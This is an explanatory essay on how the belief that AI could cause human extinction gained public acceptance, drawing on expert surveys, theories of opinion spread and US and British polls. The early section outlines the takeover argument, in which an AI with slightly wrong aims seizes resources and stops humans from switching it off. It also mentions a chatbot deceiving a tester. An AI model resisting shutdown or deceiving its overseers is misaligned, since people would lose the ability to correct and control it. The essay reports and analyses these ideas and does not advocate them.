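# How the claim that AI will kill everyone gained public acceptance

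## The claim and the rival explanations of its spread

The extinction claim is that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being, or will unless people stop developing it. Writers and researchers developed its present form from the late 2000s, many of them on the website LessWrong, whose members are known as rationalists. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour of work, then supplied money and recruits. The researchers, donors, charities and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI make up the AI safety movement. For most of two decades, few people outside that movement took up the claim. By autumn 2026, United States senators were repeating it, and majorities of Americans told pollsters they saw at least a moderate risk.

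### From "could" to "will"

People who "accept the claim" may accept quite different things. In its weak form, the claim is only that AI could cause human extinction, which even someone who puts the chance at 1% accepts. A much bolder form is that extinction is more likely than not. The strongest form is that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, it will kill everyone. Because this claim is conditional, someone who expects governments to ban superintelligence in time can accept it and still expect humanity to survive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes close to this position, arguing that avoiding extinction requires a halt that binds every relevant company and government.

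The claimed outcome shifts too. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, so a future in which everyone survives as a powerless dependant of machines counts as an existential catastrophe. The same paper's evidence that company leaders understand the danger includes a prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He put the odds of a civilisation-wide catastrophe, which could leave billions of people alive, at between one in ten and one in four.

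The believers' argument runs roughly as follows. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed. They train a system until its behaviour looks right rather than writing its goals line by line, so they are unsure what it is aiming at. Almost any aim is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, which writers on AI safety call instrumental convergence. A system whose aims are slightly wrong would therefore tend to take what humans need and block their interference. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two well-known versions of this step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that human beings are themselves made of "conveniently located atoms", and Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote that a machine indifferent to humans might wipe them out while pursuing something else. Humans would lose a contest with a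 far more capable opponent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalists' founding writer, holds that the work of matching the machine's goals to human ones has to succeed on the first try.

The weak form needs all of these steps to be possible. The bolder forms need them to be likely, which is a demanding requirement. If the argument has five independent steps and each has a 90% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 59% chance; at 50% each, it has a 3% chance. Believers in the strong form reply that the steps are not independent and that many routes lead to the same end, so multiplying the probabilities understates the danger.

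### What AI researchers think

The best-known evidence on expert opinion is an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). One wording of the question concerned the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Journalists can quote either figure accurately, but the two leave readers with different impressions.

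A second wording specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and the median rose to 10%, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Different people got different wordings, so no individual contradicted themselves, but these answers look more like rough signs of unease than measured probabilities.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) both objected to the framing of the survey questions. In mid-2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London asked researchers an open-ended question about what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and 8.8% named misinformation. Of the full sample of 4,260, 87% thought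 that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

Katja Grace, who leads the older survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. About 15% of the people she invited took part, against 4% for the London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire; they analysed 4,260 answers from 99,516 invitations. Grace also checked whether worried researchers were overrepresented in her sample. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5%. This is a good answer to the charge of a skewed sample but a weaker one to the complaint about framing, because a person who writes down 5% without remembering ever having thought about the subject may well have taken the idea from the question.

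The two surveys conflict less than their authors suggest. Grace asked how probable an outcome was, while the London team asked about something closer to salience, or how important people consider an issue relative to others. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, and people can widely agree with a claim while ranking the issue low.

Newer surveys have changed the question again, so the results show no clear trend. Between May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, a far lower bar than extinction. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if progress is rapid. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*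 (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though they could favour this for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Individual estimates in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, is listed there at 10–20%, but at 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 put AI safety in the spotlight, according to *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), and more researchers gave numbers in public afterward. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI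 and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they differ in time frame and assumptions.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from how people picture AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a tool without drives of its own, which its owners can always turn off, while those in the other see it as an agent that will come to protect itself. The instrumental-convergence step sounds plausible to people who see AI as an agent and like a category mistake to people who see it as a tool.

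### Explaining belief and disbelief alike

Experts are so divided that it would beg the question to say the public accepted the claim because people caught up with the science, or earlier ignored it because it was silly. For such cases, sociologists of science have the principle of symmetry, which David Bloor set out in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). It holds that the same types of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones. Earlier scholars had tended to explain errors by money, pressure or temperament, and truths by the evidence alone. Under this principle, anyone who traces belief in AI extinction to donors' interests should also ask who pays and trains the people who dismiss it.

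Each camp attributes the other's view to ignorance. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstandings of AI research. Field gives the opposite explanation. In his sample, the least concerned experts knew the least about safety concepts, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Ignorance may explain part of the divide. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to study the arguments for worrying, and the safety researchers in Field's sample knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

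Finding the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Health charities and governments spent heavily to persuade people that smoking causes lung cancer, and many smokers believed it because of an advertisement. They were right, though most of them never saw the evidence. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging whether a belief is true by its origin. But the origin does affect how much weight other people should give to someone's belief. If a speaker would have issued the same warning whatever the facts were, the listener learns very little about AI from it.

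### Seven explanations

One explanation is that the claim spread through organised persuasion. Donors, many of them effective altruists, paid for research posts, policy staff and publicity, and the claim spread where they spent their money. On the sceptical side, technology investors spend money to oppose regulation.

The media can amplify a claim without anyone planning or funding the effort. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw gave the classic account of this in 1972, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and compared the answers with the space that news outlets gave each issue. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. Agenda-setting is the media's power to decide which issues people think about, while framing influences what they conclude. Robert Entman defined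 framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, to promote a particular view of what the problem is, who caused it, how to judge it and what to do. For example, reporters can present a chatbot that deceives a tester as a faulty product or as a mind trying to escape.

Critics of AI coverage sometimes use a stronger term, moral panic. Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) by studying how the British press treated scuffles between youth gangs at seaside resorts. In his account, a condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The media present it in stereotyped form, and editors, clergy, politicians and experts then pronounce on it. Later writers who use the term have stressed disproportion, meaning alarm greater than the threat deserves. This makes the term hard to apply to fear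 of extinction from AI, because judging whether that fear is disproportionate requires an estimate of the risk, which is itself in dispute.

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium magazine, combines the persuasion and media explanations in one sequence. First, intellectuals describe a process that would end civilisation if taken to its extreme. Some of them then vividly describe this happening within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the description without the caveats. Landau-Taylor finds this pattern in fears of aerial bombing, overpopulation and nuclear winter, and thinks the public loses interest in each predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years. The history is suggestive, but he picks cases in which the worst did not happen, and a civilisation that had been destroyed could not have produced such an essay. He grants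 that each prediction must be judged on its own reasoning.

Elite cues are signals from trusted or prominent people that others use in place of their own judgement. People can notice that a Nobel laureate is frightened even though hardly any of them can assess an argument about machine goals. The one-sentence statement on extinction that hundreds of researchers and executives signed in 2023 was almost purely a cue, since it contained no argument. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on the subject in *AI going rogue?*, say that the eminence of such scientists gives the idea considerable legitimacy and media attention. LeCun's dismissals of the idea are also elite cues.

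Bareis and colleagues also suspect self-interest. They argue that alarming claims about what AI can do bring Silicon Valley figures attention, political power and venture capital. On this view, a company that warns about its own product is advertising the product's power, or inviting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. But self-interest could just as easily lead a company to call its product safe.

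Believers usually prefer a simpler account, in which people watched AI improve and misbehave and drew the natural conclusion. The record of expert opinion fits this account less well than one might expect, at least up to 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, a period that includes the launch of ChatGPT, researchers' forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier. Yet researchers did not come to think AI more dangerous. Their median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The public may have reacted differently, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

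Alternatively, people may accept the extinction claim because they already resent AI for other reasons. Someone who resents AI over a lost job, a copied illustration or a data centre next door has little reason to defend it against a further charge. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms from a list (disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime), all far less severe than extinction. If resentment explains the claim's spread, people will agree with the claim when a pollster reads it out but seldom raise it themselves.

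The last explanation is that belief reinforces itself. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the mechanism in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily it comes to mind. Each time someone voices a fear, it comes to mind more easily for others, who find it more plausible and voice it in turn. Kuran and Sunstein attributed this process to an informational force and a reputational one. People take the apparent beliefs of others as evidence, and they say what will win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. Kuran and Sunstein added that activists, whom they called availability entrepreneurs, try to start such cascades on purpose. For politicians, the reputational force acts on the Overton window, the range of positions they can hold in public without serious damage to their careers. A senator takes less of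 a risk by talking about extinction once a few others have done so and kept their seats.

These accounts differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | When acceptance should rise | Who should accept the claim first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organised persuasion | Some time after grants and campaigns begin; little where nobody campaigns | The audiences that campaigners chose, such as officials, students and viewers of paid videos |
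| Media amplification | Within weeks of heavy coverage, fading when coverage moves on | Heavy followers of the news, whose sense of the issue's importance should move more than their beliefs |
| Elite cues | In jumps, after a prominent person speaks | People who trust the speaker; a partisan split if one party's leaders take the claim up |
| Company self-interest | Around product launches, fundraising and debates on regulation | Investors, legislators and others who believe what companies say about their products |
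| Progress and incidents | After striking new systems or accidents, in every country where people use them | Heavy users and technical workers, whatever their politics |
| Anger on other grounds | Alongside layoffs, higher power bills and fights over data centres | People who already dislike AI and would accept most charges against it |
| Cascades | Slowly, then abruptly, with no event big enough to account for the jump | People with the least information of their own |

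ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within about six months newspapers were full of AI, famous scientists had signed open letters and AI companies were raising large sums. At least four of the seven explanations therefore predict a rise in the spring of 2023, so dates alone will not separate them. Looking at who changed their mind is a better test. Cases in which one cause operated without the others are better still, such as an experiment that shows a message to randomly chosen people. The explanations can also be linked. For example, a donor may fund a charity that collects signatures, which a newspaper then reports.

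### A cascade in numbers

Cascades can arise even among people who all reason well, as Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in 1992. Suppose, for example, that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and people take turns announcing whether they think it is true. Each person has one private signal, which is right two times in three, and hears the earlier announcements but not the earlier signals. If the evidence is tied, a person goes with their own signal.

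The first person has a "yes" signal and says yes. If the second person's signal is "no", the two signals cancel, the tie-break applies and the answer is no. So when the second person says yes, everybody can work out that the second signal was "yes" too. Now a third person comes along with a "no" signal. Each "yes" signal multiplies the odds that the claim is true by two, and the "no" signal halves them:

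2 × 2 × ½ = 2, or odds of two to one, which is a probability of 67%.

The third person should therefore say yes, despite their own evidence. The fourth can see that the third would have said yes with either signal, so they learn nothing from that answer and are in the same position as the third. The same is true of everyone after them, so a thousand people may say yes on the basis of two signals.

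A cascade can also settle on the wrong answer. The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9; otherwise they cancel and the process starts again with the next pair. One cascade in five is therefore wrong, however long the queue. If the same thousand people had pooled their signals, they would almost never have been wrong. The same calculation applies to a cascade of "no", so respectable people could have dismissed the extinction claim for decades on evidence just as thin.

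Such agreement is easily overturned. Two "yes" signals give odds of four to one, so a newcomer whose private information is right more than four times in five should ignore the crowd and rely on that information. This is one reason an insider's word might move opinion more than another thousand signatures. Real people also hear reasons, not just votes, and many trust their own hunches more than the arithmetic justifies. Still, when Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran a game of this kind with students in the 1990s, using coloured balls drawn from urns, cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

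AI systems have since added another source of agreement that may rest on little independent evidence. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that humans do not have. If five chatbots each put the risk at roughly 10%, they are probably drawing on much the same human writing.

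## What polls show the public believes

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group close to effective altruism, asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and 4% picked AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Opinion moved between those dates, but much less than the two figures suggest, because agreeing that AI might be a threat takes far less conviction than naming it the most likely cause of extinction. Most Americans accept the weak form of the claim, that AI might threaten human survival, when a pollster reads it to them. Roughly one in six hold something like the strong form, and very few treat AI as a pressing political issue.

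### One question over three years

The polling company YouGov has the longest series of comparable answers. It has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility of AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) first asked 20,810 adults this question on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in the largest AI projects. Of those adults, 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

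The preceding questions might have raised that figure. One was about whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and another quoted the letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from the media and social media, YouGov ran a second poll within days. This time it began by asking about the end of humanity from any cause, listed AI with eight other dangers, and asked about a pause later. It also let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, which 10% did. Concern was again 46%, so priming doesn't explain the first result.

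Concern had fallen slightly by November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and was lower still in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025). It then rose, and by spring 2026 it was almost back to its starting level (YouGov, *AI*, 2026).

| Date of poll | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
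| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% |

Some of this movement is chance. A poll of about 1,100 people has a margin of error of around four points, and the margin on the difference between two such polls is larger:

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points.

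The nine-point fall from April 2023 to March 2025 is too big to be sampling error, especially as the first poll was so large. The six-point recovery by June 2025 is only just too big, and the two-point rise after that could easily be sampling error.

Several explanations of how the claim spread do not easily account for the fall in concern. AI systems improved enormously between spring 2023 and March 2025, so concern should have risen if people were basing their views on the technology itself. The AI safety movement's continued campaigning should also have raised it. Media amplification fits better because it would produce a jump in concern followed by a fade. But YouGov had not asked Americans this question before the open letter, so nobody knows how high concern normally was before then.

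Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% by mid-2023, after ChatGPT and the public statements on extinction risk (YouGov 2023). AI was the only cause on the list to have gained since the previous year, but it was still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%). The news seems to have changed which causes people had in mind more than whether they expected extinction, since only about one in ten Britons expected an extinction event in their lifetimes, no more than before.

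Concern about extinction also tends to move with general opinion of AI. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, roughly the same period in which concern about extinction recovered. Gallup (2026) found a similar dip and rise in the share of adults under 30 who thought AI does more harm than good, from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. This pattern is consistent with people who resent AI for other reasons also accepting the claim that it will cause extinction. But that can't fully explain the trend, because young adults ended up far more hostile to AI than they were in 2023, while concern about extinction among all adults only returned to its earlier level.

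In YouGov's polls up to April 2026, about as many Americans were concerned within two weeks of the first famous open letter as three years later. This flat result counts against the premise that the public came to accept the claim, whatever changed among politicians and journalists in that time.

### The polls of September 2026

On 13–15 September 2026, after a series of warnings from inside the AI industry, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The majority in the headline is the 63% total of these three groups. Without the "moderate" group, an easy answer for people with no firm view, the total drops to 37%.

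The 17% may be the more surprising number. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only about one AI researcher in twenty put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment above 70%. If respondents meant what they appear to have meant, members of the public are more likely to be certain of doom than the experts were.

The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll, released on 30 September, comprised 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. The poll also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater worry for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Malicious use was also the most common answer among AI researchers in the London survey. The believers' argument is mainly about machines that nobody controls, so only a third of Americans chose the danger that believers usually emphasize. The other two-thirds don't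 necessarily reject the argument, because the question made people choose between two dangers and they could fear both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans did worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Most also wanted to slow the technology's development rather than stop it.

Polls show little sign that the events of that September changed people's minds on broad questions about AI. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll conducted with the research centre NORC. Its headline figure is only one point above the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from a February survey. Pew let people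 say they were not sure, and 16% did. Of those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying much the same in May.

Concern about AI has become more politically divided. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending the human race in 2023. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Answers to other questions show a similar divide. Around the start of June 2026, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press poll four months later, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only half of Republicans did. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of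 Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in mid-September.

We would expect a split like this if people take cues from political leaders they trust. President Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk and opposed a slowdown, which gave people who trusted him a reason to discount what they heard from AI companies. But part of the gap predates September, and liberals may have turned against the AI industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. The split is also not very large. In the Politico poll, 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris.

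People can evidently distrust AI executives and still think their warnings are sincere. Only 24% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of respondents in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### How the wording moves the answer

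Between April and September 2026 the headline figure for concern went from YouGov's 45% to Quinnipiac's 73%, which looks like a landslide. Some of that comes from the choice of answers. YouGov offered "not sure" and 18% took it, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's sample gave no opinion. If YouGov's undecided people had split like everyone else, its figure would have been

45 ÷ (45 + 38) ≈ 54%.

That accounts for nine of the 28 points. The other 19 could come from the September news, from differences between the two samples, or from Quinnipiac's softer wording, in which AI "could potentially threaten" survival. There is no way to tell how much each contributed without a poll that puts one survey's question to the other's sample.

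Rethink Priorities objects to asking people whether they are "concerned". Those who say yes may mean that extinction is probable, that it would be dreadful, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can truthfully say they are very concerned. Asking how likely people think extinction is avoids this ambiguity, but the answers vary just as much. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which set no time limit, 44% said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity. When Rethink Priorities set a limit that same month, 22% thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% thought so within ten. The most common single answer was "not at all likely".

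People also seem to answer "somewhat likely" readily. In the same YouGov poll, 25% of Americans said it was at least somewhat likely that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, and 62% said so of an act of God. Perhaps a quarter of the public will call almost any apocalypse likely when a pollster asks about it. The 44% figure for AI is about nineteen points higher than the figure for aliens, which is a real difference but a much smaller one than 44% suggests by itself.

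People are also more frightened by a particular danger than by the general category it belongs to. YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race before mentioning any causes, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66% were concerned. The second figure should not be higher, since anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more probable than a vaguer statement that includes it. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, from early 2026, may show the same effect. In that survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly below the figure for AI alone a month later. The figure should have been much higher, since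 nuclear weapons are also a technology.

Bolder statements can get more agreement than cautious ones. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a Yahoo and YouGov survey from autumn 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity". In the same survey, 60% thought it likely that AI would help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change. At least 13% of respondents must have given both answers (53 + 60 − 100). The two answers are compatible, but some people seem to agree with whatever large claim about AI they are shown. The following summer, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Only 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. It is very unlikely that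 Americans' pessimism halved in eight months.

Questions that make people choose between causes give the lowest numbers for AI. When Rethink Priorities allowed one choice, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed up to three, 16% of Americans included AI, almost the same as the British figure from two years earlier. These results are low partly because someone who thinks AI is slightly less dangerous than nuclear war can't say so. Limiting choices also makes party differences harder to interpret. In YouGov's American poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

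The table sets these wordings side by side, from the most agreement to the least. All samples are American except where it says otherwise.

| What people said | Poll | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, adults | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico/Public First, reported by Anadolu Agency, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 63% |
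| Somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | Yahoo/YouGov, reported by Android Central, autumn 2025 | 53% |
| Concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | YouGov, April 2026, 1,099 citizens | 45% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will end humanity, no time limit | YouGov, April 2023, 1,000 citizens | 44% |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, reported by Jain, May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | 27% |
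| At least moderately likely within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023, 2,444 adults | 22% |
| "Almost certain" that AI will destroy humanity | Politico/Public First, September 2026, 2,064 adults | 17% |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | 17% |
| AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025, 1,128 citizens | 16% |
| At least moderately likely within ten years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023, 2,444 adults | 9% |
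| AI the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023, 2,444 adults | 4% |

None of these questions separately measures belief in the strong form of the claim, that AI will kill everyone if somebody builds superintelligence. The share of people who answered "almost certain" is the closest estimate of how many believe it, but it may miss believers who expect a ban to prevent superintelligence.

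Questions about less extreme outcomes also show little growth in concern. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (May 2023) reported that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. Destroying humanity is a more extreme outcome, so Politico's 63% suggests that opinion hardened somewhat over three years. But a majority thought AI could be catastrophic in some way almost as soon as pollsters asked.

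When questions are of the same type, their exact wording matters little. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it included the open letter's argument alone, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. Rethink Priorities described the letter more neutrally and found 51% in favour. These differences are small compared with the gap between 4% and 73%.

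### Who is most concerned

If people were forming their views by watching AI improve, heavy users and technical workers should be the first to accept the claim. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, so frequent users weren't just more anxious about everything.

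Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, twice the share among those 65 and older, and younger people probably also use chatbots more. The young were also more concerned than the old about asteroids and alien invasion, by about the same margin. Some of the concern that seems to come from what people learn by using AI may therefore reflect a general readiness among young adults to believe that the world is ending. Thirty percent of them thought it at least somewhat likely that humanity would end within ten years. In early 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, about the same as the 41% of all Americans who were.

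Frequent users are fairly optimistic about AI in other respects. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly expected its effect on society to be positive and 27% negative, while the public as a whole was more likely to expect a negative effect than a positive one. Enthusiasm and fear of extinction seem able to coexist in the same group, as they do among AI researchers.

Cascades depend on what people think others believe. Rethink Priorities, unlike most pollsters, asked about this by having respondents guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction by AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said so themselves. Some respondents may have hidden their own fears to avoid seeming unhinged. Or people may have heard a lot about the subject that spring and overestimated how many others were convinced,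 which is how an informational cascade starts. Rethink Priorities could not tell which explanation was right, and people may just be bad at guessing percentages.

### A low priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who expected extinction and put AI in their top two. AI was therefore a top-two issue for roughly one in thirteen of the voters who expected extinction and about one in eighteen of all other voters (4% out of 73%). Because the figures are rounded, it is impossible to tell whether these rates differ. Voters who expected extinction seem to have been scarcely more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

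Less strict questions give similar results to a top-two question, on which an issue could come third for half the country and still score nothing. In April 2023, 72% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that in daily life they worried only a little or not at all about negative effects of any kind from AI. How much people worried depended more on whether they expected AI to do general harm than on whether they expected it to cause extinction. In Britain the same year, only 17% said their first thoughts about AI were of its apocalyptic potential, while 52% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

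In April 2026, YouGov polled people on fifteen possible harms from AI. The share who were very concerned ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for misleading deepfakes, with 45% for the loss of human jobs. Only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, about half the figure for the lowest item on the list. Extinction is therefore probably not on people's minds in the way that a war or a recession is.

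Worry about jobs has grown most clearly. TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI* reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, connect job loss with the continuing rise in young adults' concern. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that losing jobs, including his own, was his number one concern. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots come back to kill people, and said that people relate to it. He knew the extinction claim and didn't reject it, but he was thinking about self-driving trucks on the interstate.

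Jain expects this could change fast. He compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and made the issue concrete. On this view, people already have an opinion about AI but will act on it only after a crisis. The 6% figure dates from before September 2026, so it can't show whether that month's warnings were enough of a crisis to make people act.

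The public can broadly support restrictions on AI without believing that it will cause human extinction. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. About eight in ten Americans told the Associated Press that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Support for a pause, a more drastic step, has not obviously grown since 2023. That year, Rethink Priorities found 51% for a pause and 25% against, though its question was about a particular temporary proposal. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue for its benefits.

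Few people have protested over the claim, as far as press coverage shows. The Associated Press ran a photograph with its October 2026 story of protesters outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, and the caption called them "a small group". If New Yorkers are like other Americans, about a million adults in the city think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. One photograph can't show the movement's size, and low turnout is weak evidence of insincerity, since most people who fear nuclear war have never marched against it either. Some may see no point in protesting. The truck driver, asked where AI was heading, said there was nothing he could do to control it.

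## The donors and organisations that built the movement

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, aged 20, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that a superintelligence would not be friendly to people unless its builders worked out how to make it friendly, and that almost nobody was trying. The institute took up this problem, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It stayed small and relied on donations from a few rich admirers such as Peter Thiel, a founder of PayPal.

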